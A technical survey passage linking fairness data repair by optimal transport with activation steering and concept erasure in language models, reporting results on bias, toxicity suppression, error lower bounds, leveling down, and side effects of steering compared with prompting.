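In 2024 Singh and colleagues tested both edits on Bias in Bios, the collection of short biographies also used to test LEACE. They moved men's biographies toward women's, though preliminary tests suggested that the direction made little difference. They then trained a classifier to predict which of 28 professions each person had. The table shows the gap between the genders, measured as in the LEACE tests, with the classifier's accuracy in brackets.

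| Model | No edit | LEACE | Difference of means | MiMiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.155 (79.9%) | 0.137 (79.7%) | 0.141 (79.7%) | 0.093 (78.5%) |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 (67.6%) | 0.093 (67.0%) | 0.094 (67.0%) | 0.070 (66.0%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.143 (78.6%) | 0.133 (79.5%) | 0.139 (79.7%) | 0.085 (78.3%) |

The difference of means and LEACE gave nearly the same results, as expected, since both equalize averages and little else. MiMiC reduced the gap much further and lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points. It also did better than a post-processing method from fairness research based on optimal transport, which lowered accuracy by about five points on BERT and GPT-2. Some of the gap remained after every edit. The edits match men and women as a whole, while the gap compares men and women within each profession.

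Another experiment varied how closely the protected attribute was tied to the outcome. A classifier labeled tweets in African-American English and Standard American English as positive or negative. Before editing, its bias grew with the share of African-American English tweets that were positive. After either edit, the bias no longer depended on that share. When half of the African-American English tweets were positive, editing lowered accuracy only from 75.9 to 75.1 percent. Accuracy after editing was just 63.5 percent when 95 percent of them were positive, presumably because dialect and sentiment then carried almost the same information.

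The toxicity results were weaker. The researchers fitted both edits to online comments that people had rated for toxicity, then applied them to the last hidden state of GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, as it generated each token. The model generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. The researchers used a larger version of GPT-2 to compute perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Lower values usually mean more fluent text.

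| Edit | Toxicity of the worst continuation | Share classed as toxic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 25% | 24.7 |
| Difference of means | 0.33 | 16% | 28.0 |
| MiMiC | 0.29 | 9% | 30.7 |

DExperts, an earlier method that needs additional trained models, reached 0.21 and 2 percent with a perplexity of 27.2. Singh and colleagues suggest that their own method did worse because they fitted the edits to the last position of finished sentences but applied them at every position.

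### One internal value at a time

A hidden state with 4,000 entries has a covariance matrix of 16 million numbers, too many to estimate well from a few hundred sentences. In Activation Transport, Rodríguez and colleagues therefore treat each entry separately, as Feldman and colleagues treated the columns of a table. The method has five steps.

1. Run a few hundred toxic and equally many clean sentences through the model, and average each internal value over the positions in a sentence.
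2. For one internal value, sort the toxic sentences' figures and the clean sentences' figures, and pair them by rank.
3. Fit a straight line T(a) = ωa + β that predicts the clean figure from the toxic one with the smallest squared error.
4. Do this for every value at the first layer that the method edits. Run the sentences through the model again with these edits switched on, fit the next layer, and continue to the last.
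5. When the model is in use, replace each value a with (1 − λ)a + λT(a). To suppress a concept, do this only if a lies in the range of the toxic examples.

Step 5 uses the geometric repair formula, with the clean class as the target. Step 2 uses the same rank matching as the SAT example. Step 3 simplifies this matching by using a straight line, which can match the average of the clean figures and roughly their spread, but not the shape of their distribution.

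The least-squares slope is the covariance of the paired figures divided by the variance of the toxic ones:

ω = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / Σ(aᵢ − ā)²

The slope formula in the 2024 preprint has the variance of the clean values in the denominator, which must be a mistake. If the toxic values are 0, 2 and 4 and the clean ones are 0, 1 and 2, the correct slope is 1/2 and the line fits every pair. The printed formula gives a slope of 2, which would turn 4 into 5 instead of 2. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026), which extends the method, gives the correct formula.

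Rodríguez and colleagues also test a simpler variant, Mean-AcT, which fixes the slope at 1 and so adds the difference of means at every layer. They show that most earlier steering methods are variants of this shift. They argue that their λ is easier to interpret than the strengths in those methods, since λ = 1 always means full transport. For a pure shift, however, (1 − λ)a + λ(a + β) equals a + λβ, the formula the earlier methods use. The advantage therefore has to come from the slope, and one experiment supports this. When the researchers made a model write about everyday things such as footballs, the full version worked best near λ = 1, while Mean-AcT needed a λ of about 2.5.

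Activation Transport doesn't check whether a text is toxic before editing it. Where the edit applies, it multiplies the distance between the class averages by the slope ω, so a slope near 1 leaves the concept about as easy to detect as before. In the example of two test scores with correlations of +0.8 and −0.8, the method, like separate repair, would change nothing. Rodríguez and colleagues say that treating each internal value independently is a limitation, which they accepted to save memory and computation.

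A classifier and a language model acting as judge each scored the toxicity of the model's continuations of 1,000 prompts known to provoke toxic text. The edited model's perplexity on Wikipedia text measures how well it still predicts ordinary writing. MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Edit | Toxic, classifier | Toxic, judge | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
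| Gemma 2 2B | None | 4.17% | 13.4% | 13.98 | 53.1% |
| | Mean-AcT | 0.54% | 4.1% | 14.21 | 51.6% |
| | Full version | 0.56% | 4.1% | 14.79 | 51.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 5.80% | 15.0% | 9.06 | 65.3% |
| | Mean-AcT | 1.38% | 5.6% | 9.56 | 64.7% |
| | Full version | 1.35% | 6.7% | 9.56 | 64.5% |

The headline result, a 7.5-fold drop in toxicity on Gemma, is based on the classifier's scores. By the judge's scores, toxicity fell to about a third. Fitting a slope did no better than the plain shift on this task. It helped slightly on a test of truthful answers, where accuracy on Llama rose from 25.5 percent to 33.2 percent with the slope and to 32.9 percent without it.

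Dixon and colleagues ran Activation Transport again in 2026. On Gemma, the toxicity rate measured by the classifier fell from 3.3 to 0.5 percent, much as before. On a smaller Llama model with 3 billion parameters, it fell only from 3.6 to 1.9 percent, and the MMLU score dropped from 56.2 to 51.7 percent. A successor called LinEAS, which fits all layers together instead of one after another, cut the toxicity rate to 1.2 percent on the same Llama model, while the MMLU score fell only to 55.4 percent.

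The paper's own method gives more weight to the examples that most influence the model's representation of a concept. In Activation Transport, this weighting lowered toxicity further, but the small Llama's MMLU score fell to 27.6 percent, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. In LinEAS, it cut toxicity to 0.7 percent and left the MMLU score at 55.4 percent. Low toxicity alone is therefore a poor measure of whether such an edit is usable.

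### Several kinds of toxicity

Toxic comments include insults, threats, obscenities and attacks on ethnic groups. If the hidden states for these kinds of comment lie in different regions, a single steering vector may suit none of them well. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, March 2026) proposes CHaRS, a method that lets the vector vary.

CHaRS first sorts the toxic states and the clean states into separate sets of clusters. An optimal transport plan then specifies how much of each toxic cluster goes to each clean one. Each toxic cluster gets its own displacement, from its center to the average of its destinations. Del Barrio and colleagues considered the same averaging for people whose weight has to be split among several others. CHaRS moves a new hidden state by a mixture of all the displacements, giving more weight to those of nearby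 clusters.

Abdullaev and colleagues compared CHaRS with the full version of Activation Transport, editing one layer after another with both.

| Model | Toxic, no edit | Activation Transport | CHaRS | MMLU, no edit | Activation Transport | CHaRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.93% | 0.67% | 0.53% | 53.0% | 51.8% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.80% | 1.93% | 1.23% | 65.5% | 64.6% | 64.5% |
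| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.43% | 1.80% | 1.03% | 74.3% | 73.7% | 73.4% |

CHaRS left less toxicity on all three models. The researchers report no loss of general ability, although MMLU scores fell slightly on every model, by 2.3 points on Gemma. They did not compare CHaRS with the plain difference of means on this task, so we can't tell from the table how much the clusters contribute.

### What the clusters add

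Illia Makarov took up that question in October 2026, in *One Vector or Many?*, and proved an identity that limits the possible answers. Let sᵢ be the share of toxic states in cluster i and Dᵢ the cluster's displacement. Then for every transport plan,

s₁D₁ + s₂D₂ + … = v

The proof compares the average starting point with the average destination. A plan moves all of every toxic cluster, so the starting points, weighted by the clusters' shares, average to the toxic mean. It also fills every clean cluster exactly, so the destinations average to the clean mean. Subtracting the toxic mean from the clean mean gives v.

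For example, suppose three quarters of the toxic states are at 2 and the rest at 10, while three quarters of the clean states are at 0 and the rest at 4. The means are 4 and 1, so v is −3. A plan that matches the large toxic cluster to the large clean one, and the small to the small, moves the toxic clusters by −2 and −6. A plan that spreads each toxic cluster over all the clean states moves them by −1 and −9 on average. Weighted by cluster size, the mean displacement is −3 under both plans.

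A new hidden state x receives the mixture w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + …, where the weights wᵢ depend on its distance from each cluster. It follows that

movement of x − v = (w₁ − s₁)D₁ + (w₂ − s₂)D₂ + …

If the weights equal the clusters' shares, every state moves by v and the transport plan has no effect. A clustered map can differ from the difference of means only to the extent that its weights differ from those shares.

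In CHaRS's published code for toxicity, the movements barely vary between hidden states. The code forms four clusters from averages of whole texts. These averages lie close together and far from the hidden state of any single position, so all four clusters are about equally near to it. Makarov found that the average movement differed from the difference of means by only 0.7 to 2.7 percent of its length.

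The generated texts were consistent with the geometry. Makarov ran the authors' code on Gemma 2 2B and IBM's Granite 3.1 2B, comparing CHaRS with Mean-AcT at two strengths. Under limits fixed before the run, the tests counted the methods as equivalent if toxicity differed by less than 10 percent and perplexity by less than 2 percent. The methods were equivalent in all eight comparisons. When the edit was applied to only one layer at strength 2, the code's default map and the difference of means produced identical continuations for about half of the prompts.

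This is good evidence that CHaRS's clusters add little to the plain shift on these two models. CHaRS's published advantage over Activation Transport on Gemma was 21 percent, twice the limit for equivalence, but these runs did not reproduce it. The larger advantages on Llama and Qwen remain untested. Makarov also fitted each method only once. On Gemma, the edits raised perplexity far more than in the published results, so the two sets of runs may differ in some unidentified way.

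The identity also shows how to build a map that does differ. Makarov's selective variant forms 32 clusters from single positions instead of whole texts and moves each state mainly by the displacements of its nearest clusters. The table gives the number of toxic continuations out of 3,000 when states are edited at one layer with strength 3.

| Model | No edit | Difference of means | Selective variant |
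|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | about 465 | 50 | 26 |
| Granite 3.1 2B | about 615 | 128 | 30 |

The selective variant's average toxicity score was 37 to 39 percent lower than that of the difference of means on Gemma and 51 to 61 percent lower on Granite, depending on how the clustering started. Stronger edits make text less fluent, so Makarov also compared the two methods at strengths where they reached equal toxicity. There, the selective variant's perplexity was 7 percent lower on Gemma and 12.5 percent lower on Granite. Two classifiers trained on other data confirmed the toxicity result on Granite, but only one of them did on Gemma. The transport plan has to be sharp, with each cluster mapped to only a few others. With the blurred plan in the CHaRS code, the selective variant produced broken fragments of text.

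Makarov's results leave open the possibility that much of the selective variant's gain comes from a better single vector, rather than from using different vectors for different kinds of toxic states. Another map, built from the same clusters but with almost equal weights for all of them, moves every state by nearly the same vector, which differs slightly from v. Like the selective variant, it left about 30 percent less toxicity than the difference of means at strength 3. The selective variant beat this map on Granite but not significantly on Gemma, and the two maps differ in more than one setting, so even the Granite result doesn't show that using different vectors helps. A direct test would steer with one vector equal to the selective variant's average movement, but nobody has reported such a test.

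A steering strength of 3 has no counterpart in data repair. It moves each state three times the distance between the class averages, while λ in a repair stops at 1, where the groups coincide. Toxicity keeps falling beyond that point, which suggests that matching averages at one layer is not enough to make a model write as it does after clean text.

### Robots that a single vector cannot steer

The clearest failure of the plain shift so far comes from robotics. *DiMaS* (Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues, July 2026) edits models that take camera images and an instruction and output a robot arm's movements. The edits were meant to change the arm's speed, or how far it moves up and down, without making it fail its task.

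Near the end of the model's computation, a linear probe could separate the hidden states of fast and slow movements almost perfectly. But shifting the fast states along the probe's direction did not make them match the slow ones, because the two distributions had different shapes. The researchers call such features "linearly decodable but not linearly steerable". This fits the theory above, in which shifting by the difference of means is a full repair only when the two classes have distributions of the same shape.

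The steering method computes a transport plan between stored slow and fast states. A linear probe first checks whether a new state already has the desired property and, if so, leaves it alone. Otherwise, the method finds the most similar stored state, looks up that state's destination in the plan, and moves the new state part of the way there, using the same formula as geometric repair. It moves the state halfway by default because full transport often made the robot fail, perhaps because a full move replaces everything in the current state with a value computed from a stored one.

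DiMaS both raised and lowered the arm's speed on two models. On a set of longer tasks, slowing the arm reduced the success rate from 96 to 90 percent. The linear methods often left the speed unchanged, or changed it in the same direction whether the researchers were trying to raise or lower it. The comparison is uneven, though, because Khayatan and colleagues applied the difference of means to the part of the model that processes images and language, and DiMaS to the part that produces movements. A regression-based shift was the only method they tried in both places. The experiment shows that some linear edits fail on robots, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to transport.

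### Which clean state belongs to which toxic one

All these maps move the hidden states as little as possible, and this determines which clean state each toxic state becomes. It is a reasonable way to estimate what the same text would look like without the toxicity, but the estimate can be wrong. Simai and colleagues ask when an edit changes the concept and nothing else. To steer, they give the decoder from their erasure method the erased version of a toxic text and the label "clean".

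They prove that this returns exactly the state with the same remaining content and the new concept, provided that the ideal conditions of their erasure theorem hold and that no reshuffling of the remaining content leaves its distribution unchanged. Without the second condition, steering could change the remaining content too. Suppose that content is whether a text concerns cats or dogs, with equal probability. An encoder could store "cat" as 0 and "dog" as 1 for toxic texts and do the reverse for clean ones. The stored number would be independent of toxicity, and the decoder could rebuild every state perfectly, but steering a toxic text about cats would produce a clean text about dogs.

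Simai and colleagues call the condition mild. It holds for discrete content whenever all the possibilities have different probabilities, but it fails for every continuous distribution, because swapping high ranks with low ones leaves the distribution unchanged. Data repair has the same problem. Giving a man the score of the woman at his rank makes the groups' distributions equal, but nothing in the data shows that he would have had that score as a woman.

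The table compares data repair with the steering methods described here. A match is exact if the formula or requirement is the same, approximate if steering uses a simplified version, and absent if steering has no equivalent.

| Data repair | Steering | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric repair, (1 − λ)x + λT(x) | The strength formula in Activation Transport and DiMaS | Exact |
| Optimal transport between normal distributions | MiMiC, or the difference of means if the covariances are equal | Exact |
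| Matching each column by rank | A straight line for each internal value in Activation Transport | Approximate |
| Moving all of a person's features together | MiMiC, the clusters of CHaRS, and the stored states of DiMaS | Approximate |
| Splitting a person among several destinations | Moving to the average of the destinations in CHaRS | Approximate |
| Repairing each feature in light of the earlier ones | Fitting each layer after editing the earlier ones | Approximate |
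| A recorded group for every person | A probe or a distance rule in MiMiC and DiMaS | Approximate |
| | No check at all when the same vector goes to every state | Absent |
| The barycenter as a target | The clean class is the target | Absent |
| An amount of repair that ends at 1 | Strengths of 2 or 3 are common in tests | Absent |
| Random repair | None of these methods edits a random share of states | Absent |
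| Equal selection rates for every rule that uses only the repaired data | No such guarantee for the model's output | Absent |

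## What repair costs, and whether simpler methods do as well

Most of the edits described so far reduce accuracy or general ability somewhat. Better methods can avoid some of this loss, but when the protected attribute is related to the task, part of it is unavoidable, and researchers have worked out how large that part must be.

### A lower limit on errors

Del Barrio and colleagues' transport bound is an upper limit on the accuracy that repair can cost. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a lower limit on the errors of any program that satisfies demographic parity. It depends on each group's base rate, the share of the group that really has the outcome:

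error rate on men + error rate on women ≥ |men's base rate − women's base rate|

The proof takes two steps.

1. If a program selects a share s of a group whose base rate is b, it must be wrong about at least |b − s| of the group, because only wrong predictions can make the two shares differ.
2. Demographic parity gives both groups the same s. The two error rates therefore add up to at least |b₁ − s| + |s − b₂|, which is never less than |b₁ − b₂|.

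In the US income data that Zhao and Gordon use, 31.0 percent of men and 11.3 percent of women have high incomes. If a program must predict high incomes at the same rate for both groups, its error rates for men and women must add up to at least 19.7 percentage points. Even a program that knew everyone's income could only choose how to divide those errors between the groups. Men make up 67.3 percent of the dataset, which gives the following results.

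| Share selected in both groups | Error, men | Error, women | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.0% | 0% | 19.7% | 6.4% |
| 21.15% | 9.85% | 9.85% | 9.85% |
| 11.3% | 19.7% | 0% | 13.3% |

Selecting women at the men's rate gives the lowest overall error, but it puts every mistake on the smaller group. A lender that did this would offer loans to many women with low incomes, some of whom might be unable to repay.

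If parity is only approximate, the limit falls by the remaining gap in selection rates. For a program that sees only repaired data, that gap is at most the total variation distance between the groups' repaired data, so the limit is at least the difference in base rates minus that distance.

Zhao and Gordon also measured the loss of accuracy. They trained one neural network to predict income and a second to identify sex from the first network's last hidden layer, penalizing the first whenever the second succeeded. The lower limit in the table is 0.197 minus the gap in selection rates.

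| Weight of the penalty | Overall error | Sum of the two error rates | Lower limit | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 15.7% | 0.275 | 0.008 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.286 | 0.084 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.295 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.360 | 0.169 | 0.028 |

With a weight of 5, the network closed most of the gap and lost 0.9 percentage points of accuracy. That loss is much smaller than the theorem might suggest, because the theorem's limit applies to total errors and this network was already making more errors than the limit requires. The theorem doesn't explain the last row, where a heavier penalty added 3.5 points of error and hardly changed the gap.

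The same limit applies to hidden states, and it is most severe when the concept and the task are the same. Suppose a developer fully erases toxicity from a model's hidden states and then uses those states to moderate comments. The moderation system should flag all toxic comments and no clean ones, so the base rates are 1 and 0. The error rates on toxic and clean comments then add up to at least 1, which is no better than guessing.

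### How much information can survive erasure

Zhao and Gordon's limit is about one task. A developer who erases a concept from hidden states may not know what others will use them for, and wants to keep as much information as possible. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, show how much can survive. If the erased state Z is independent of the concept C, the information it shares with the original state X satisfies

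I(X; Z) ≤ H(X | C)

The ideal erasure described by Simai and colleagues keeps exactly this amount. The limit also holds, though, without their assumption that the remaining content is independent of the concept.

The unavoidable loss is H(X) − H(X | C), the information that the hidden state X carries about the concept C. For a yes-or-no concept, this is at most one bit. That is little compared with the information in a vector with thousands of entries, but a task may depend on it.

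Keeping as much information as possible doesn't guarantee a useful result, either. Suppose the hidden states stand for four equally common kinds of people: male nurses, male surgeons, female nurses and female surgeons. X contains two bits, and an erasure that hides gender can keep at most one. Merging the two kinds of nurse and the two kinds of surgeon reaches that limit and preserves profession. Merging male nurses with female surgeons, and male surgeons with female nurses, also hides gender and keeps one bit, but nobody could tell a person's profession from the output without knowing their gender. Optimal transport reduces this danger because it favors merging states that are close together, while entropy doesn't depend on the distance between states.

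Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume that there are finitely many hidden states, more of them than there are groups, and that no state occurs in two groups. Their method reaches the limit if the groups also have the same list of probabilities, in any order. They write that the limit is out of reach otherwise. That is true of rules that send each state to a single value, but a random rule can still reach it if the output can take more values. Suppose half the men are surgeons but only a quarter of the women are, and consider this rule:

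| Original state | Share of its group | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Male nurse | 50% | 1 |
| Male surgeon | 50% | 2 or 3, equally often |
| Female nurse | 75% | 1 two thirds of the time, otherwise 2 |
| Female surgeon | 25% | 3 |

Both groups get outputs 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 50, 25 and 25 percent, so nobody can infer gender from the output alone. Anyone who also knows the gender can recover the profession exactly, which is the condition for reaching the limit. Del Barrio and colleagues' exact repair splits people between several points in the same way.

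A program that doesn't know the gender might guess "nurse" for output 1 and "surgeon" for outputs 2 and 3. It is right about every man but wrong about the nurses with output 2, who make up a quarter of all women. The error rates for men and women add up to 0.25, which is the difference in base rates. This erasure therefore keeps all the information it can, but the program still makes as many errors as Zhao and Gordon's limit requires.

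In tests on artificial data, INLP and LEACE kept most of the information but leaked the concept, while two older nonlinear methods hid the concept but lost much of the other information. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' method hid the concept completely and, when the groups had matching probabilities, kept as much other information as the theory allows. They also used it to erase gender from word vectors and religion from OpenAI's vectors for online comments. There it leaked less than any of the other methods and kept about as much information as the nonlinear ones. It lost slightly more than the theory predicts, perhaps because they had to estimate the distributions from samples.

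### Leveling down

A loss may be worth accepting if somebody benefits from it. Suppose a scan detects a disease in 90 percent of the men who have it and 70 percent of the women. A hospital that can't improve the scan for women could equalize the rates by ignoring some of the men's positive results, but this would leave more men untreated without helping any women.

Philosophers call this leveling down. In 2023 Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell criticized researchers in fair machine learning for treating equality as the goal by default, without doing the measurement and analysis that could justify leveling down. Cruz and Hardt (2023) explain in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* how it can happen. To give every group exactly the same error rates, a program may have to make some predictions at random for all but one group, which keeps accuracy for those groups below the best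 it could achieve. In one of their examples, allowing the rates to differ by five percentage points removed the need for randomness.

The charge of leveling down is strongest in areas like medical diagnosis, where a correct result for one person takes nothing from anyone else. It doesn't apply to every loss of accuracy. When an employer has ten jobs to fill, turning down one applicant leaves a job open for another. Johndrow and Lum's repair of criminal records wasn't leveling down either, because it shifted false predictions of a new arrest from Black defendants to white and Hispanic ones.

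Some defenders of group fairness concede the objection and change the goal. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, repeat an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Ten people each need five units of medicine to survive, and there are forty units. If everyone got four units, all ten would die, but giving five units to each of eight people could save those eight. Hertweck and colleagues argue that what each individual ought to get should depend on an ideal of justice, which need not be equality. Real systems always fall short of the ideal, and group fairness criteria are used to check whether the shortfalls harm some groups more than others. On this view, a hospital would first aim to detect every case, and discarding correct results would count against it.

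Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell propose another remedy, a minimum rate for every group, such as detecting at least 80 percent of cases. The hospital could meet that minimum only by improving the scan for women. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines equality with a baseline for each group, and the baseline rules out leveling down. Egalitarians can also reply that they object only to inequality that results from unjust treatment, so they have no reason to discard the men's results. All these replies give up the idea that equal rates, which full repair achieves, are enough for fairness.

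If a developer erases gender from a language model's representations to make its decisions more equal, and the model becomes less accurate for both men and women, the result may also be leveling down. Average accuracy can't show whether this happened, because it doesn't separate the groups. An edit against toxicity is different because it benefits the people whom the model would have insulted, while the loss of general ability affects everyone who uses the model. That exchange can be fair, but if a simpler method would have prevented the same insults with a smaller loss, the additional loss benefits nobody.

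### Adjusting the outputs instead

In fairness work, the obvious simpler method is post-processing, which here means setting a separate cut-off score for each group. Cruz and Hardt tested whether more elaborate methods do better. They trained 11,000 models in 11 tests on six datasets, the largest with 2.3 million rows. They measured fairness by equalized odds, which requires every group to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate.

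A fairness method can look good because its underlying model predicts well. To control for this, Cruz and Hardt "unprocess" each model by choosing the group cut-offs that make it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. They then take the most accurate model and adjust its cut-offs to reach each level of fairness. On every dataset, that model matched or beat all the others at every level, within the margin of error.

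Only two of the methods in the comparison change the data before training, and neither uses optimal transport. One, learned fair representations, trains a new encoding of each person that hides their group. It was very fair but greatly reduced accuracy. The other, the correlation remover, subtracts from each column whatever a linear regression on the protected attribute predicts. For a yes-or-no attribute, this is the same edit as the version of LEACE that always has the labels, so the study included one concept erasure method.

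The correlation remover also gave a poor trade-off between fairness and accuracy. But on two of the five census datasets, the most accurate model after unprocessing had been trained on the remover's output, so equalizing the averages evidently destroyed little useful information there.

Cruz and Hardt's study is weaker evidence against Feldman and colleagues' repair or Del Barrio and colleagues'. Those methods aim at demographic parity, which conflicts with equalized odds when base rates differ. In that case, a perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds but violates parity. A fair test would include transport repairs and score them on demographic parity. The closest evidence is Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues' experiment, which is consistent with Cruz and Hardt's results. It found that repairing a model's score reduced accuracy much less than repairing every input column.

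Post-processing also requires knowing each person's group at the moment of decision and controlling the decision, and someone who publishes a dataset can do neither. Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data. In theory, group cut-offs will be close to optimal if the model's scores are close to the best possible, which Cruz and Hardt think is likely for tabular data. They leave text and images to future work.

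They also left out the German credit dataset, on which a classifier had done no better than chance after full repair. The dataset is small, dates from 1973 to 1975, and has coding errors that make it impossible to recover a person's sex. Feldman and colleagues repaired it for age, so the coding errors didn't affect them, but the small size and old data are reasons not to put much weight on the classifier's failure.

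### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning

The simplest way to change a language model's behavior is to give it written instructions. *AxBench*, a set of tests by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), compares steering against such instructions and against fine-tuning, which is further training on examples. The tests used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The goal was to make the model work a concept into its answers to unrelated requests. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the request, and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

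Wu and colleagues also tested how well the methods detect a concept, using the AUC as the score.

| Method | What it changes | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The request | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | Hidden states, by a trained edit | 0.741 | |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | All the model's weights | 0.676 | |
| LoRA | A small set of added weights | 0.615 | |
| ReFT-r1 | Hidden states, by one trained vector | 0.543 | 0.938 |
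| Difference of means | Hidden states | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Hidden states | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | Hidden states | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting scored highest, and its lead grew with model size: its average score rose from 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the difference of means stayed at 0.24. The difference of means and the linear probe were among the best methods at detection but among the worst at steering. Khayatan and colleagues found the same mismatch in robots, which is another reason not to judge an edit by a probe.

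Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, although it edits hidden states and leaves the weights unchanged. If we count it as steering, the lesson is instead that edits trained on the desired output do fairly well and edits computed from averages do badly. Data repair resembles the second kind, because it matches distributions without checking what a later program will do with the data.

Later work has narrowed the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, came close to LoRA's score with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks hidden states down into many features, few of which are active at once. They used labeled examples to choose the features. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, trained edits that vary in strength from token to token to imitate what a prompt does to the hidden states. These edits compared well with prompting on the AxBench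 tasks, but prompting remained better at complex instructions.

The AxBench score counts only two side effects, those on relevance and fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and also measured effects on knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to misuse. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without causing more side effects on average.

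The table shows part of the trade-off on the smaller model. Changes are given on the same scales, from 0 to 2. A-PSR is Heyman and Vandeputte's method applied at every layer.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

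A-PSR and LoReFT can produce a stronger effect than prompting, but their answers are less relevant. The difference of means is harder to justify, since it was worse than prompting in every column. It also kept only 46 percent of its overall benefit when the requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, while prompting kept all of its own.

Two other studies also found that steering reduces quality. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, found that steering by features changed behavior but reduced accuracy and coherence, while a simple prompt changed behavior modestly with no measurable loss. They tested one steering method on one family of models. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which covers 50 behaviors, steering matched or beat prompting for personality traits and harmful dispositions, but did much worse at imitating public figures. The coherence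 score was 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting.

This evidence is much more relevant to steering than to erasure. AxBench tests whether a method can make a model add a concept, and a method that is bad at adding the Golden Gate Bridge might still be good at suppressing insults. A prompt can't erase information from hidden states, so it wouldn't help a company that wants to share them without revealing gender. The comparisons of concept scores also don't show what happens when a user tries to persuade the model to ignore its instructions, which is when a developer might most want an edit that the user can't alter. Finally, the two Gemma models are small and date from 2024.

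### Side effects on other behaviors

Steering one behavior can change dozens of others, whereas Feldman and colleagues' repair of one column leaves every other column unchanged. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured these side effects for 67 behaviors in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They computed a steering vector for each behavior as a difference of means and kept the roughly 50 vectors per model that reliably changed the intended behavior. They then applied each vector at five strengths to 96 prompts, and a separate language model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviors.

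Between 33 and 50 percent of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behavior. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points across the range of strengths. Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, so the effects come from the particular directions rather than from disturbing the model in general. Much of the variation followed one pattern, in which answers became either more elaborate or more terse.

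The effects of two traits on each other often differed. In the smallest model, steering toward thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of traits with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26 percent had effects with opposite signs.

This makes a common safety check unreliable. Developers measure the angle between two steering vectors and assume that nearly perpendicular vectors won't interfere with each other. The angle between A and B is the same as the angle between B and A, so it can't predict when A and B will have opposite effects on each other. The angle explained at most 19 percent of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23 percent. A steering vector nearly perpendicular to the one for refusing harmful requests could still change how often the model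 refused.

The finding also weakens the assumption, which steering inherits from repair, that moving each case as little as possible protects unrelated content. A small change to a column in a table of applicants has a clear meaning, but the geometry of a hidden state seems to be a poor guide to which behaviors will change.

Ong and colleagues had more success when they took the later layers into account. They used ordinary text to estimate how a change at one layer carries through to a later one, and used probes to read off the result. Without steering the model, they correctly predicted whether a behavior would increase or decrease in 68 to 78 percent of the cases their method flagged as major side effects. That is accurate enough to help a developer decide what to test first, but the tests are still necessary.

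Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved unrelated abilities, and that reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement. But other side effects are harmful, and some of them concern safety. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tested five methods on three families of models, using 18 datasets. Social behaviors were the most vulnerable, with scores falling by up to 76 percent. Steering a model's tendency to refuse requests often damaged its moral judgment, and steering it to make up fewer facts shifted the political views in its answers, in ways that varied from model to model. A developer therefore can't assume that an edit with few side effects in one model will have few in another.

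## When a repair meets data it was not fitted on

Researchers fit a repair or a steering edit on one set of cases and then use it on others. An employer might fit a repair on the few applicants who stated their sex on a survey, and then apply it to ten years of applications. A developer might fit an edit on a few hundred sentences for a model that will answer millions of prompts. The new cases can differ from the old ones by chance or because something has changed, and they often lack the labels the repair needs.

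### Learning from a small sample

In *Optimal Transport for Fairness*, Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024) fit a repair on a small labeled sample and apply it to a large archive. They treat each column separately, in three steps.

1. They place evenly spaced points across the range of the sample and estimate each group's distribution on those points.
2. They compute the barycenter and a transport plan from each group to it.
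3. For a new person, they pick one of the two nearest points at random, favoring the nearer one. They then draw the repaired value at random from that point's destinations in the plan.

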